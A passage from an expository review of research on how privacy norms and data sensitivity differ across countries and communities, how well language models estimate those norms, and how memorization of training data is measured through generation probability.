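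The order of the types was much the same in all three countries. Schomakers and colleagues found a correlation coefficient of 0.91 between Germany and the United States, 0.87 between Germany and Brazil, and 0.89 between Brazil and the United States. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of ratings rise exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Almotairi and Bataineh found coefficients of 0.93 between Saudi Arabia and Germany, 0.79 between Saudi Arabia and the United States, and 0.78 between Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Both teams take these results as support for Markos and colleagues' hypothesis that there is an international consensus about which data is more sensitive.

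Two countries' sensitivity ratings can correlate perfectly even when people in those countries disagree about how much protection something needs. If Germans rated three types of data 3, 6 and 9 and Brazilians rated them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation coefficient would be 1. A list of types that runs from passwords to the names of pets will also produce a high correlation almost anywhere, because hardly anyone disagrees about the two ends. The disagreements are about the types in between. When Schomakers and colleagues sorted the types into high, medium and low groups, those in a different group from before included credit scores, licence plates, social network profiles and sexual preference.

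A binary scheme needs a single cut-off between sensitive and non-sensitive items. One just below passwords and bank details would suit every country in these surveys. A cut-off of 5.5, the middle of the ten-point scale, would protect private phone numbers in Germany (7.6) and the United States (6.6) but not in Saudi Arabia (5.2), and a mother's maiden name in the United States (7.2) but not in Germany (5.0) or Saudi Arabia (4.1). A graded scheme could rank items in the same order for everyone and let each country choose its own cut-offs. That would handle the difference in levels between Brazil and Germany, but not differences in order, such as for a mother's maiden name, which Americans rate above a phone number and Germans well below it.

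Some of these differences have practical causes. Americans gave their social security number the highest rating, 9.40, because other people can do a lot of damage with it. Germans gave theirs 7.94, since it is used for much less in Germany. Almotairi and Bataineh similarly suggest that Saudis rated religion and occupation low because no security check in the country relies on them. People seem to be rating expected harm, at least in part, though they don't always estimate it well. Germans rated a pet's name lowest even though it is a common answer to the security questions that protect accounts.

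### Prices for privacy

People give up nothing when they rate information as sensitive, and they often say that they care about privacy and then give their data away, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that many experiments on the paradox mislead because they treat all personal information as interchangeable. Someone can consistently worry about her medical records and hand over her email address for a discount.

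Asking people to trade privacy for money can bring a study closer to their actual behaviour. The Technology Policy Institute's *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively* reports choice experiments in twelve countries, six surveyed in 2019 and seven in 2022, with the United States in both rounds. Respondents chose between versions of a service, such as a bank account that pays two dollars a month and shares the customer's balance, and one that doesn't share it. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much money people would need to share each type of data.

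The institute then compared the prices between pairs of countries, and about 97% of the correlations were positive, most of them close to 1. As in the rating surveys, countries ranked the types of data similarly but differed in the levels they assigned. People in France, Germany and Britain asked for the most money, while Italians did not. In almost every country, people asked high prices for financial data and contact details, and did not value health data more than other types.

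These results are better evidence of a common order than the ratings are, because a respondent who wants to protect everything has to give something up. They are weaker evidence of how much people in each country value privacy. The institute adjusted the prices for the cost of living, but a few dollars a month still mean more to someone with a low income, so a low price in a poorer country may reflect need rather than indifference. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers suspect that some respondents ignored the money because the payments were small.

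The institute concludes that countries could agree on which data to protect most, but that the efficient level of protection might differ between them. It also suggests that the GDPR's Europe-wide reach goes too far if the aim is to match citizens' preferences. This reasoning assumes the law should follow the average citizen's preferences, but averages are a poor guide for some of the data the GDPR protects most strictly.

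### Majorities rating their own data

Belen-Saglam and colleagues ran a cluster analysis on the British ratings and found four groups. The top group contains passwords, bank credentials, credit card numbers, national identity numbers and passport numbers. The next contains health conditions, sex life, criminal records, income and current location. The lowest contains hair colour and the names of pets, along with religion, ethnic origin, political affiliation, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The last five are on the GDPR's Article 9 list, which does not include credit card numbers.

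The wording of the question explains some of this mismatch. Respondents rated how sensitive each type of data was "to you", so most were thinking of their own religion or sexual orientation, and most belonged to majority groups that face little danger if others learn this about them. Belen-Saglam and colleagues cite earlier research making the same point about sex at birth, which is likely to be more sensitive for transgender people than for others.

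An average hides such people almost completely. Suppose that 95 people in a hundred rate the sensitivity of their religion as 2 on the six-point scale, and the other five, who risk being attacked for theirs, rate it as 6. The average is (95 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 100 = 2.2, only 0.2 higher than it would be without those five.

A bigger survey would estimate the same average more precisely. To learn what the five people think, researchers have to sample them deliberately and report their answers separately, and few do. *Taste for Privacy* (2026) collected 2,912 responses from 782 people about sharing information with 17 kinds of recipient, from friends and relatives to police officers, but the researchers still had to merge demographic groups because each had too few people.

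Surveys sometimes can't include the most dangerous facts. Almotairi and Bataineh left sexual preference and alcohol consumption off the Saudi list because homosexuality and drinking are crimes there. Saudi respondents would probably want to keep these facts secret more than most others, while Germans and Americans rated sexual preference near the middle of the scale. Omitting sexual preference therefore probably makes the agreement between the countries look stronger than it is.

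A grader could instead use the ratings of the people whom a fact could hurt most. This would give religion and sexual orientation high grades, in line with Article 9, but it would also mean withholding some answers that most people wouldn't mind. The grader would also need evidence about who is at risk, which is harder to collect than an average rating.

### Where the scale itself shrinks

Thir and Wawra (2025), in *Data Protection and Information Privacy*, surveyed 727 data protection professionals in seven countries, with 87 to 115 in each. The professionals rated 33 categories of data, most of them drawn from the countries' own laws, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were highest in the United States and lowest in Japan. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated categories also varied by country, which matters more for grading. In Ghana, average ratings ran from 2.79 for diet to 4.61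 for account logins, a gap of 1.82 points. The gap was 1.32 in Germany, 0.93 in China and 0.66 in Japan.

If the Japanese figures reflect real opinions, a five-level scheme would give almost every category about the same grade in Japan. Thir and Wawra describe a tradition in which insisting on privacy can seem uncooperative, and the Japanese word for privacy, *puraibashi*, is borrowed from English. But the narrow range may also come from how people answer surveys. Respondents in some countries avoid the ends of a scale whatever the question, and a researcher who compares averages can't tell this habit from a real lack of strong views.

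Thir and Wawra warn that Chinese respondents may have censored their own answers to questions about data protection, because criticism of the government can have consequences. Translation can also shift the results. Schomakers and colleagues found that "license plate number" and "vehicle registration number", two items on the American list, are the same thing in German.

### When the recipient and the purpose change

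The rating surveys didn't tell people what would happen to the data, so they had to guess. Schomakers and colleagues left this out on purpose to get a "pure" picture, and they argue that this suits the internet, where data often ends up in unforeseen places. According to the theory of contextual integrity, such ratings should change once people know who receives the data and why.

Belen-Saglam and colleagues tested this in the second half of their British survey. Respondents imagined talking to a health or financial service, and said how comfortable they would be disclosing each of 20 types of data. In each scenario they spoke to either a person or a chatbot, and were either anonymous or identified. The type of service made the largest difference. With both people and chatbots, respondents were much more comfortable giving medical details to the health service and financial details to the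 financial one. They preferred telling a person for nearly two-thirds of the 20 types, and preferred the chatbot for none. Being anonymous made only a small difference, mainly for information about sex life and sexually transmitted diseases.

Researchers compare countries by describing complete transfers of information and varying one part at a time. *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?* (Vitak, Liao and colleagues, 2023) uses short scenarios that vary in five ways: who uses the data, the type of data, the amount, what the user infers from it, and the purpose. One scenario might have a local government use a year of someone's phone location data to identify the places they visit, in order to improve traffic. Removing unrealistic combinations left 5,232 scenarios. In 2019, 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people each rated how concerned they would be about 32 randomly selected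 scenarios, producing about 25,000 ratings.

Dutch respondents were less worried when the police or local government used the data, while Americans were more worried. Using data to prevent crime, rather than to reduce the spread of disease, also lowered Dutch concern and raised American concern. The kind of data made a clear difference to Americans, who worried most about their emails, but no statistically significant difference to the Dutch, for whom it mattered most who used the data.

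Respondents in both countries were more concerned about an organisation inferring their sexual orientation than about any other inference in the study, including their mental state and political views. British respondents had put sexual orientation in the lowest sensitivity group when it was an item on a list. The samples differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but someone could plausibly be unconcerned about the item on a list and still object to an employer inferring it from their messages.

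These shifts are modest compared with the general level of worry. Average concern was 4.20 out of 5 in the American sample and 3.95 in the Dutch one, so people disliked most of the scenarios whoever was involved. The samples also differed in makeup. The Americans were workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, 60% of them men, while the Dutch sample was representative of the population. The researchers had also asked how "appropriate" each use was, but Dutch has no direct equivalent, and the closest substitute, *gerechtvaardigd*, suggests legality, so they reported only the answers about concern.

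In *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, Gerdon (2024) surveyed 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022 and 1,795 in May 2023, and 1,110 of them took part both times. Each person rated the appropriateness of four scenarios, in which researchers or public agencies use data for the good of society, on a seven-point scale. The data came from health records, smartphone locations, household energy use or social media. The recipient was a university, an internet company or, except for social media data, a public agency. Depending on the scenario, people could opt in, opt out, or opt out with an ethics board also deciding on each request.

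Health data was the most acceptable type to use in Germany and Spain, and in the United Kingdom it was level with energy data in the first wave and ahead in the second. This nearly reverses its place in the British ratings, where medical diagnoses were among the more sensitive items. Gerdon's respondents still considered health data private. People who rated a type of data as more sensitive were less willing to approve its use, but health data kept its lead after Gerdon accounted for this. Respondents apparently saw a good reason to share it. Public agencies were also relatively less acceptable as recipients in Germany than in Spain or the United Kingdom.

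Gerdon found that the type of data had the strongest effect of the factors he varied, while Vitak and colleagues, who studied Americans and the Dutch, found that it hardly mattered to the Dutch. The difference probably comes from the scenarios. All the data in Vitak and colleagues' study came from phones and online accounts. Gerdon's four types came with their own purposes, such as studying diseases or planning roads, so a respondent who preferred the health scenario may have been expressing approval of medical research. He acknowledges that his design may have exaggerated the effect of data type.

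The agreement between countries on which types of data are sensitive therefore holds only in part. None of these studies gave people in several countries the same long list with the same recipients and purposes, so there is no coefficient comparable to the 0.91 between Germany and the United States. Passwords would probably stay at the top whoever asked for them, since almost nobody has a good reason to receive one. The sensitivity of health data, location and political views depends much more on the recipient, and people in different countries trust different recipients. The shipping firm's assistant might therefore need to grade Ines Halvorsen's phone number differently in Jeddah than in Hamburg, and to answer a police officer who asks for it differently in Amsterdam than in Chicago.

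### Countries and cultures

Researchers often explain such differences by national culture, using scores that the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed for dimensions such as individualism. They usually predict that people in individualistic countries want more personal control over their data. Li's *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Contextual Information Norms in Users’ Privacy Decision-Making* supports the general idea. Li modelled survey data from eight countries on sharing information with governments, companies and employers, and did two further studies of social networks. Norms varied between national cultures, most of all between individualistic and collectivistic ones.

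Gerdon's results don't fit this pattern. The United Kingdom has the highest individualism score of his three countries and Spain the lowest, yet British respondents were the most accepting overall and showed no clear preference for opting in over opting out. Three European countries may be too alike to reveal the effect of individualism. But Saudi Arabia and Germany have very different Hofstede scores, and their ratings of data types correlated more closely than those of any other pair. The similar methods may explain part of that agreement, since the Saudi team copied the German questionnaire and its six-point scale, while the American and Brazilian figures came from an older survey.

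Differences between countries also reflect laws, institutions and recent events, which can change quickly. Vitak and colleagues note that Dutch trust in local government fell sharply after their survey, following the pandemic and a scandal over racial profiling by the tax authorities. A policy that relaxed its rules for Dutch officials based on the 2019 data would have been out of date within a couple of years.

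Habit can change ratings as well. In *Does Travel Stage Matter?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 318 people how comfortable they were sharing 31 types of data before, during and after a holiday. They were more comfortable sharing their name, gender and date of birth than most other data, which the researchers think is because booking sites always require them. If so, this is a small example of the drift in norms that critics of contextual integrity fear.

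### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The surveys so far treat sensitivity as a matter for the individual the data describes. But some information doesn't describe any individual, and the interest in protecting it belongs to a group. For example, everyone in a community may know a sacred song without having the right to share it. No single member can consent for the others, and removing names from a transcript doesn't protect the song.

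*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, conducted in 2024 and early 2025, about how generative AI should treat their cultures. The researchers asked whether there were any parts of respondents' culture that AI tools should never represent, and those who said yes described them in their own words. Religion and tradition stood out among these "redlines". Asked separately which three parts of their identity mattered most to their culture, 48% of respondents chose religion or tradition, more than any other answer.

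Religion was near the bottom of the British and Saudi ratings. This is compatible with the Google survey's findings because the questions were about different things. People may not mind a website knowing that they are Muslim or Catholic, and still object strongly to a machine depicting what they hold sacred. A scheme that grades "religion" as one type of data would miss this difference. However, the Google survey is weaker evidence about disclosure, because it is about depiction and many of the worries concern misrepresentation and stereotypes. With disclosure, the objection is that accurate information has reached the wrong people.

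The survey's national samples can also hide groups within a country. Caste was among the three most important identities for 12% of respondents in India and 11% in the United Arab Emirates, and for 4% or fewer elsewhere. The researchers do not report comparisons between groups within a country, so it isn't clear how answers differed among castes or religious minorities. The sample from Cameroon had only 56 people, and respondents in India and Nigeria had to answer in English.

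### Labels that carry a community's rules

Indigenous communities have long dealt with this problem because museums, universities and archives hold many recordings and photographs of their ceremonies. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which set out what these communities expect of anyone who holds their data. Under "authority to control", the community decides how others may use its data, even if a researcher made the recording and a museum owns the tape.

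Local Contexts' *TK Labels* describes the Traditional Knowledge Labels as a way for Indigenous communities to attach their own conditions to heritage that is already circulating online. A community can mark material as sacred or ceremonial, as restricted by gender under its customs, or as made specifically for outsiders. It can also limit use to certain seasons. Communities in several countries helped develop and test the labels.

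Suppose an online archive holds a recording of a story that a community tells only in winter. A label can include this rule, and a librarian who plays recordings to visitors can follow it. In the terms of contextual integrity, a seasonal rule is a condition on the transfer, and a gender restriction limits the recipients. Neither rule assigns a degree of sensitivity. It would be wrong to call the story "medium sensitive", because a listener may hear all of it in January and none of it in July. The labels are therefore good evidence that sensitivity depends on the setting and the community, but they give little support to the idea that it comes in degrees, since a yes-or-no rule that takes account of the date and the listener would be enough.

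A weakness of the labels is that they don't stop anyone from copying the file. Local Contexts calls them an "educative and informational strategy", which means they rely on people reading them and choosing to comply.

### Restricted material in training data

Very little is known about how much restricted Indigenous material AI training data contains. Nobody seems to have published a count, and one would be hard to make because outsiders often can't tell a secret story from a public one. There is reason to expect some, since developers collect text from the web in bulk, and books by anthropologists and missionaries have described ceremonies without permission for well over a century. An archive may label material as restricted in its catalogue, but the label is lost when someone quotes a passage on another website, and it may also be lost when a program extracts only the plain text from the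 archive's own page.

Once a story is in the training data, rules about who may hear it and in which season are difficult to apply, because the model's weights are the same for every user all year. The software around the model could check these rules before answering if it could identify the story and had some information about the person asking. If it can't, the developer has to keep the story out of training. That protects the story but also removes it from the answers of a system that the community might want to use, for example to teach its children.

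A filter can find phone numbers by their format, but to have a secret story filtered out, a community would have to reveal it to the developer. Communities could avoid this by asking developers to leave out whole collections, websites or books, explaining only that the material is restricted. This binary rule would also exclude a good deal of harmless text, but for secrets of this kind it may be the only one a community can give an outsider without breaking its own rules of secrecy.

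## Whether models know whose norms apply

Few communities write down rules for every disclosure, so an assistant that tries to follow their norms will mostly have to estimate them. The obvious method is to ask the language model how acceptable people in a given place would find a disclosure. Surveys suggest that people in different countries rank types of data similarly by sensitivity but differ over how sensitive each type is and which recipients and purposes are acceptable, so the model has to get those differences right.

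### Estimates for 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested this for everyday behaviour in general, not for privacy. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario puts one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, laughing or kissing, in one of ten situations, such as a party. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). They asked four models, all since replaced by newer ones, to predict the average rating in each society.

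Such predictions can be wrong about the size of the differences between societies or about their pattern. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and +1. A model that predicts −0.4, 0 and +0.4 puts the societies in the right order but makes the differences too small, while a model that predicts +1, 0 and −1 gets the size right but reverses the order. Eriksson and colleagues therefore measured the two separately. They measured size by dividing the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages, so 1 means that the differences are as large as in the survey. They measured pattern by correlating the estimates with the survey averages across societies, one scenario at a time.

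| Model | Size of differences between societies | Pattern of differences between societies | Ordering of scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half, and they were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Sampling error in the survey explains only a little of this, since correcting for it raises the size ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54 and the pattern correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models did well on the correlation across the 150 scenarios within one society, shown in the last column, so they predicted what people generally find rude better than how societies differ.

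Stretching the estimates to correct their size would be a mistake. If a model's estimates have a correlation r with the truth and a size ratio c, the best prediction multiplies each estimated difference from the average by r/c. For GPT-5 that is 0.27/0.49, or about 0.55. The calculation is rough, because both figures are averages over many scenarios, but it implies that GPT-5's estimated differences between societies are already too large, given how weakly they correlate with the truth.

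An assistant that relied on such estimates to grade sensitivity would treat nearly every community alike. Its estimate of the probability that a disclosure is appropriate would stay close to the world average and would cross the threshold for speaking at about the same point everywhere.

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the share of respondents who saw vulgarity as the problem, possibly because people write more about cultural differences of that kind. If so, privacy norms could be hard for models, since people often leave them unstated.

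Norms also change. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated change with an older survey of 26 of the societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for between 46% and 52% of scenarios. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have scored 56%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%.

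### Prompts in local languages

The main test used English prompts, although the survey respondents had answered in their own languages. The researchers repeated the test with the survey's translations for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The pattern correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the shortfall in size shrank by 22% to 69%.

Some of that gain may be spurious, because a model may give higher numbers in one language than in another. To check, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using each country's own language brought the estimated differences between countries closer to the survey results in two models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison, because respondents there had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between these two countries, whether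 the prompt was in English or Arabic.

The language of a prompt can also move different models in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, a 2026 audit of how models' answers vary with culture, compared prompts that named the same country but were written in either English or the local language. Using the local language moved Claude's answers further towards collectivist values, and Gemini's towards personal autonomy.

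When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. Real Americans' ratings were a looser match, ranking between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. An assistant that ignores where its users are would therefore apply something like the norms the model attributes to the United States.

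### How far people agree about one text

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, tested how people and models judge privacy, without asking about particular countries. They chose 250 texts from ten collections, including medical questions, company emails, Reddit confessions and restaurant reviews. Each of 677 people from 45 countries rated 20 of the texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Thirteen models rated all 250 on the same scale.

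The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between ratings of the same text. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to the texts at random. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. Among all participants, alpha was 0.39, so people rating the same text disagreed 61% as much as they would have by chance.

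The average for pairs of participants was higher, at 0.54, but this figure is less reliable because two people who each rate 20 of 250 texts have fewer than two texts in common on average.

The larger models agreed closely with the average human rating, and much less with individual people. Part of the difference comes from averaging about 55 ratings per text, which cancels out personal quirks. A sensible human rater would therefore also agree more with the average than with a random participant. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models may be more objective judges than people, since the models agree with each other more than people do. But agreement can also come from shared training. The three OpenAI models had an alpha of 0.98 among themselves, so together they add little independent evidence beyond what one of them provides.

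The 13 models rated the texts as slightly more private than people did, with an average of 2.6 compared with 2.4. Much of the difference comes from small models, and five of the seven models whose weights are not public gave lower ratings than people did. The OpenAI models gave every tweet the lowest rating, while people's average for the tweets was 1.6.

### Noise or different values

Low agreement among raters could mean that they answered carelessly or that they hold different values. Adding raters will average out carelessness but won't settle a conflict of values. Asking the same people again some weeks later could help distinguish the two, but Meisenbacher and colleagues asked each person only once.

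Most of the disagreement in ratings is between people from the same continent. The average rating was 2.4 in Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, and 2.2 in Oceania and South America. Agreement within a continent was highest in North America, where alpha was 0.49. In Africa, alpha was 0.31.

Participants' explanations suggest that many followed a rule. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others went by topic and rated anything about mental health as private. These rules match two of the bases for grading, identifiability and type of data. The five-point scale can be read either way because its descriptions mix identifying details with sensitive content. Clearer instructions could probably remove some of the disagreement between participants without changing anyone's values.

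Some judgements also appear to be unstable. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared people's decisions to allow or deny access with a model's. People then reviewed 611 model decisions that differed from their own, and agreed with the model in 49% of cases. They agreed in 60% of the cases where they had first allowed access, compared with 27% of those where they had denied it. Some of them may just have deferred to the model. But refusals seem firmer than permissions, so a grader that combines several people's judgements might reasonably give refusals more weight.

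*PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that people disagreed especially about what an AI agent had left out of a message. To take this disagreement into account, it showed models several people's annotations of the same scenario instead of letting them judge on their own opinion. This made different models' judgements agree more with each other and with labels that the researchers had carefully assigned by hand.

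### A small model that copies the grades

Using a large model as a grader is expensive and often means sending private text to another company. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, built a grader that runs on an organisation's own computers. They had Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights, grade about 200,000 English texts on Meisenbacher and colleagues' scale. They then trained much smaller models to reproduce the grades, a technique called distillation. The best has about 150 million weights.

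On texts held back from training, the trained model gave the same grade as Mistral Large 3 75% of the time. Answering "harmless" every time would have matched 46% of the time. The trained model's alpha with the average human rating was 0.74, against 0.72 for Mistral Large 3. With 250 texts, that gap could be due to chance. The trained model's average alpha with individual people was 0.51.

The small model recognised harmless texts far better than it placed the others. On a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, it scored 92 for the harmless level and between 58 and 69 for the other four. Its mistakes in the middle of the scale were mostly by one level. An organisation that only wants to flag texts for human review would therefore lose little by merging levels, and a single threshold would mostly suffice.

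Loiseau and colleagues also ran the grader on 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which experts had marked identifying details. Hiding all these details lowered the average grade from 3.25 to 1.39, while hiding a random 30% of the words instead raised it to 3.56. The researchers think this shows that the grader responds to what is hidden, not just to blanks. But hiding words can't make a text more revealing, so random blanks seem to raise the grade by themselves.

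A larger limitation is that the grader receives only the text. It would give a letter about Ines Halvorsen's epilepsy the same grade whether the letter was going to her doctor or a stranger. Loiseau and colleagues leave audience, purpose and setting to future work.

### When a norm conflicts with a preference

Even a perfect estimate of a community's norm isn't enough to decide what to do for one member. Suppose people where Ines lives usually keep epilepsy private, but she wants her colleagues to know what to do if she has a seizure. An assistant that enforces the norm would withhold information she wants them to have.

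*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests how models handle such conflicts. In one scenario, guests at a meal in India should wait for the host to begin, but one guest would rather eat while the food is hot. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. Mistral 7B almost always followed the norm, even when both people in a scenario preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference most often. Most of the six models in the main test were small, but larger models showed similar trends.

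The country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models gave more weight to personal preference in Western and Latin American settings, and more to the norm in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones. If the same pattern held for privacy, the models would give less weight to an Indian employee's wishes about her own diagnosis than to a British employee's.

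Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 scenarios and what was socially appropriate. People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, probably because they know how varied their compatriots are and have only a simple picture of people elsewhere. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, since people should be surest about the place they know best.

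The models often chose the same option as the human majority, but they were bad at identifying the scenarios that divided people. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini. This matters in practice because an assistant needs to distinguish settled norms from contested ones to decide when to ask. Telling a model to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender improved some models' results and worsened others'.

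### How little data there is on privacy

There is much less data on how privacy norms differ between cultures than on how manners do. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *PrivacyLens*, a test of whether AI agents leak information, mainly from American norms. They tried to extend it by searching CultureBank, a database of cultural knowledge, for the word "privacy", but had only 24 usable norms after removing irrelevant entries. A search for one word will have missed some, but no larger collection was available to them.

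One of the 24 norms is "In the Jewish community, individuals keep pregnancies private". An agent would also need to know which Jewish communities this describes, how far into the pregnancy it applies and who may know sooner. Shao and colleagues tested nine models on the 24 cases. GPT-4 leaked information in three and Claude 3 Sonnet in eight. These are too few cases to judge much about how well either model handles other cultures, and both models are now long out of date.

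Other privacy tests rely on ratings from even narrower groups of people. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses reference ratings from five people, all at American universities, and describes its benchmark as grounded in American norms.

Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 944 people in Germany and Singapore how a smart speaker should respond when others might overhear. Their paper, *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, is one of the few to compare countries directly. The situation, including the topic and who was present, predicted people's preferences better than their personal traits did. A boss's presence mattered regardless of how close the person was to the boss, while the effect of friends or family being present depended on closeness. Models given the same scenarios departed from people's expectations, particularly where the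 right answer depended on culture.

### What to trust a model's grade for

A model's sensitivity grades are good enough today for roughly sorting English texts, especially for separating harmless ones from the rest. They probably also show fairly well which disclosures most people would find worst. They are a poor guide to how norms differ between communities, and they can't replace asking the person concerned. A sensible system would take a default grade from the model and adjust it using surveys, an organisation's rules or the user's choices.

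General statements of preference help only modestly on average. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, giving two models each person's own privacy statement raised agreement with that person's decisions by an average of 4.0 percentage points for one model and 2.6 for the other. Agreement rose by as much as 55 points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others. Asking people about the particular disclosure would probably work better, but it would interrupt them more.

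### Norms inferred from nationality

An assistant that guesses someone's country from their name or language, instead of asking, may apply the wrong country's norm. Halvorsen is a Norwegian surname, but Ines may have taken it by marriage or grown up in Lisbon.

Even a correct guess about nationality doesn't help much. Suppose 70% of people in a country want their diagnoses kept from colleagues, and a model identifies the majority view correctly four times out of five. Applying the model's answer to everyone would then suit 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of people on average. Because of their nationality, the other 38% would get a policy they don't want.

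Guessing whose norms apply can also introduce stereotypes. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, asked GPT-4o to write down the social norms in film plots from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from those countries found its norms about as accurate as human-written ones, more generic, and less stereotyped. But when the researchers asked the model to predict whether people from a given country would agree with a norm, its predictions were stereotyped. An assistant that applies norms by nationality has to make the same kind of prediction.

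Mistakes would most harm people who differ from their country's majority. A woman may have emigrated because of how people at home treat her religion or sexuality. An assistant that assumes her relatives are entitled to know about her private life could expose her to the people she left. Guessing her background is also a sensitive inference, since Article 9 of the GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data.

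Contextual integrity suggests a better starting point because it ties norms to settings, such as a workplace or a hospital, rather than to nationality. The shipping firm can write its own rules for personnel files and ask Ines what she wants colleagues to know, without guessing where she is from. Developers can't do the same for the millions of people whose details are in a model's training data, so they have to rely on a default grade for those people.

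## Measuring how strongly a model has memorized something

A default grade for a fact in the training data matters only if the model has retained the fact. Early research on memorization treated retention as a yes-or-no question, and many reports on new models still do. But a model can recite one text on the first attempt and retain another so weakly that no feasible number of attempts would extract it. Most memorized text lies between these extremes.

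### The yes-or-no test

The standard test takes 100 tokens from the training data, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The model uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a privacy law brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives a success rate of about 1–4% for recent large models.

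In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) explains that researchers treat 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as a minimum length because a model can match a shorter passage by coincidence. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a copyrighted book. That study gave the models a detailed summary of each excerpt, collected 100 outputs per excerpt, and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book anywhere. A book with 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book. In that much text, a phrase like "two cups on the table" will turn up by chance, and the summaries may have revealed some of the wording.

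Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine. But the paper doesn't test the same procedure on books the models weren't trained on, so nobody can say how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. Cooper helped develop rival measures of book memorization, but the objection doesn't depend on those measures being better.

### Generation probability

The yes-or-no test discards most of the information in the model's probabilities. Generation probability, the chance that a model produces a given text in reply to a given prompt, keeps it. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens:

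P(text | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the text given the prompt, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end of the text.

Suppose a model has seen Ines Halvorsen's mobile number in training, and the number takes up four tokens. After the words "You can reach Ines Halvorsen on", the model gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The generation probability is

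0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

If the model gives some wrong token a probability of 0.5 at the third position, greedy decoding will always produce a wrong number, and the yes-or-no test will detect no memorization. But chatbots usually pick among the probable tokens at random, and a chatbot doing this would give out Ines's real number in about a quarter of its replies.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different continuation, so the model failed the yes-or-no test. But the generation probability of the exact passage was 0.1431, so sampling from the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts.

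A text with generation probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to appear. The chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for the *Gatsby* passage passes 95% at 20 attempts. When p is very small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. The table shows how quickly the number of attempts grows for a 50-token text as the average probability per token falls. This average is the geometric mean, the value that would give the same product if every token had it.

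| Generation probability | Average probability per token | Average number of attempts | Time at a thousand attempts a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.96 | 7 | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 0.001 | 0.87 | 1,000 | 1 second |
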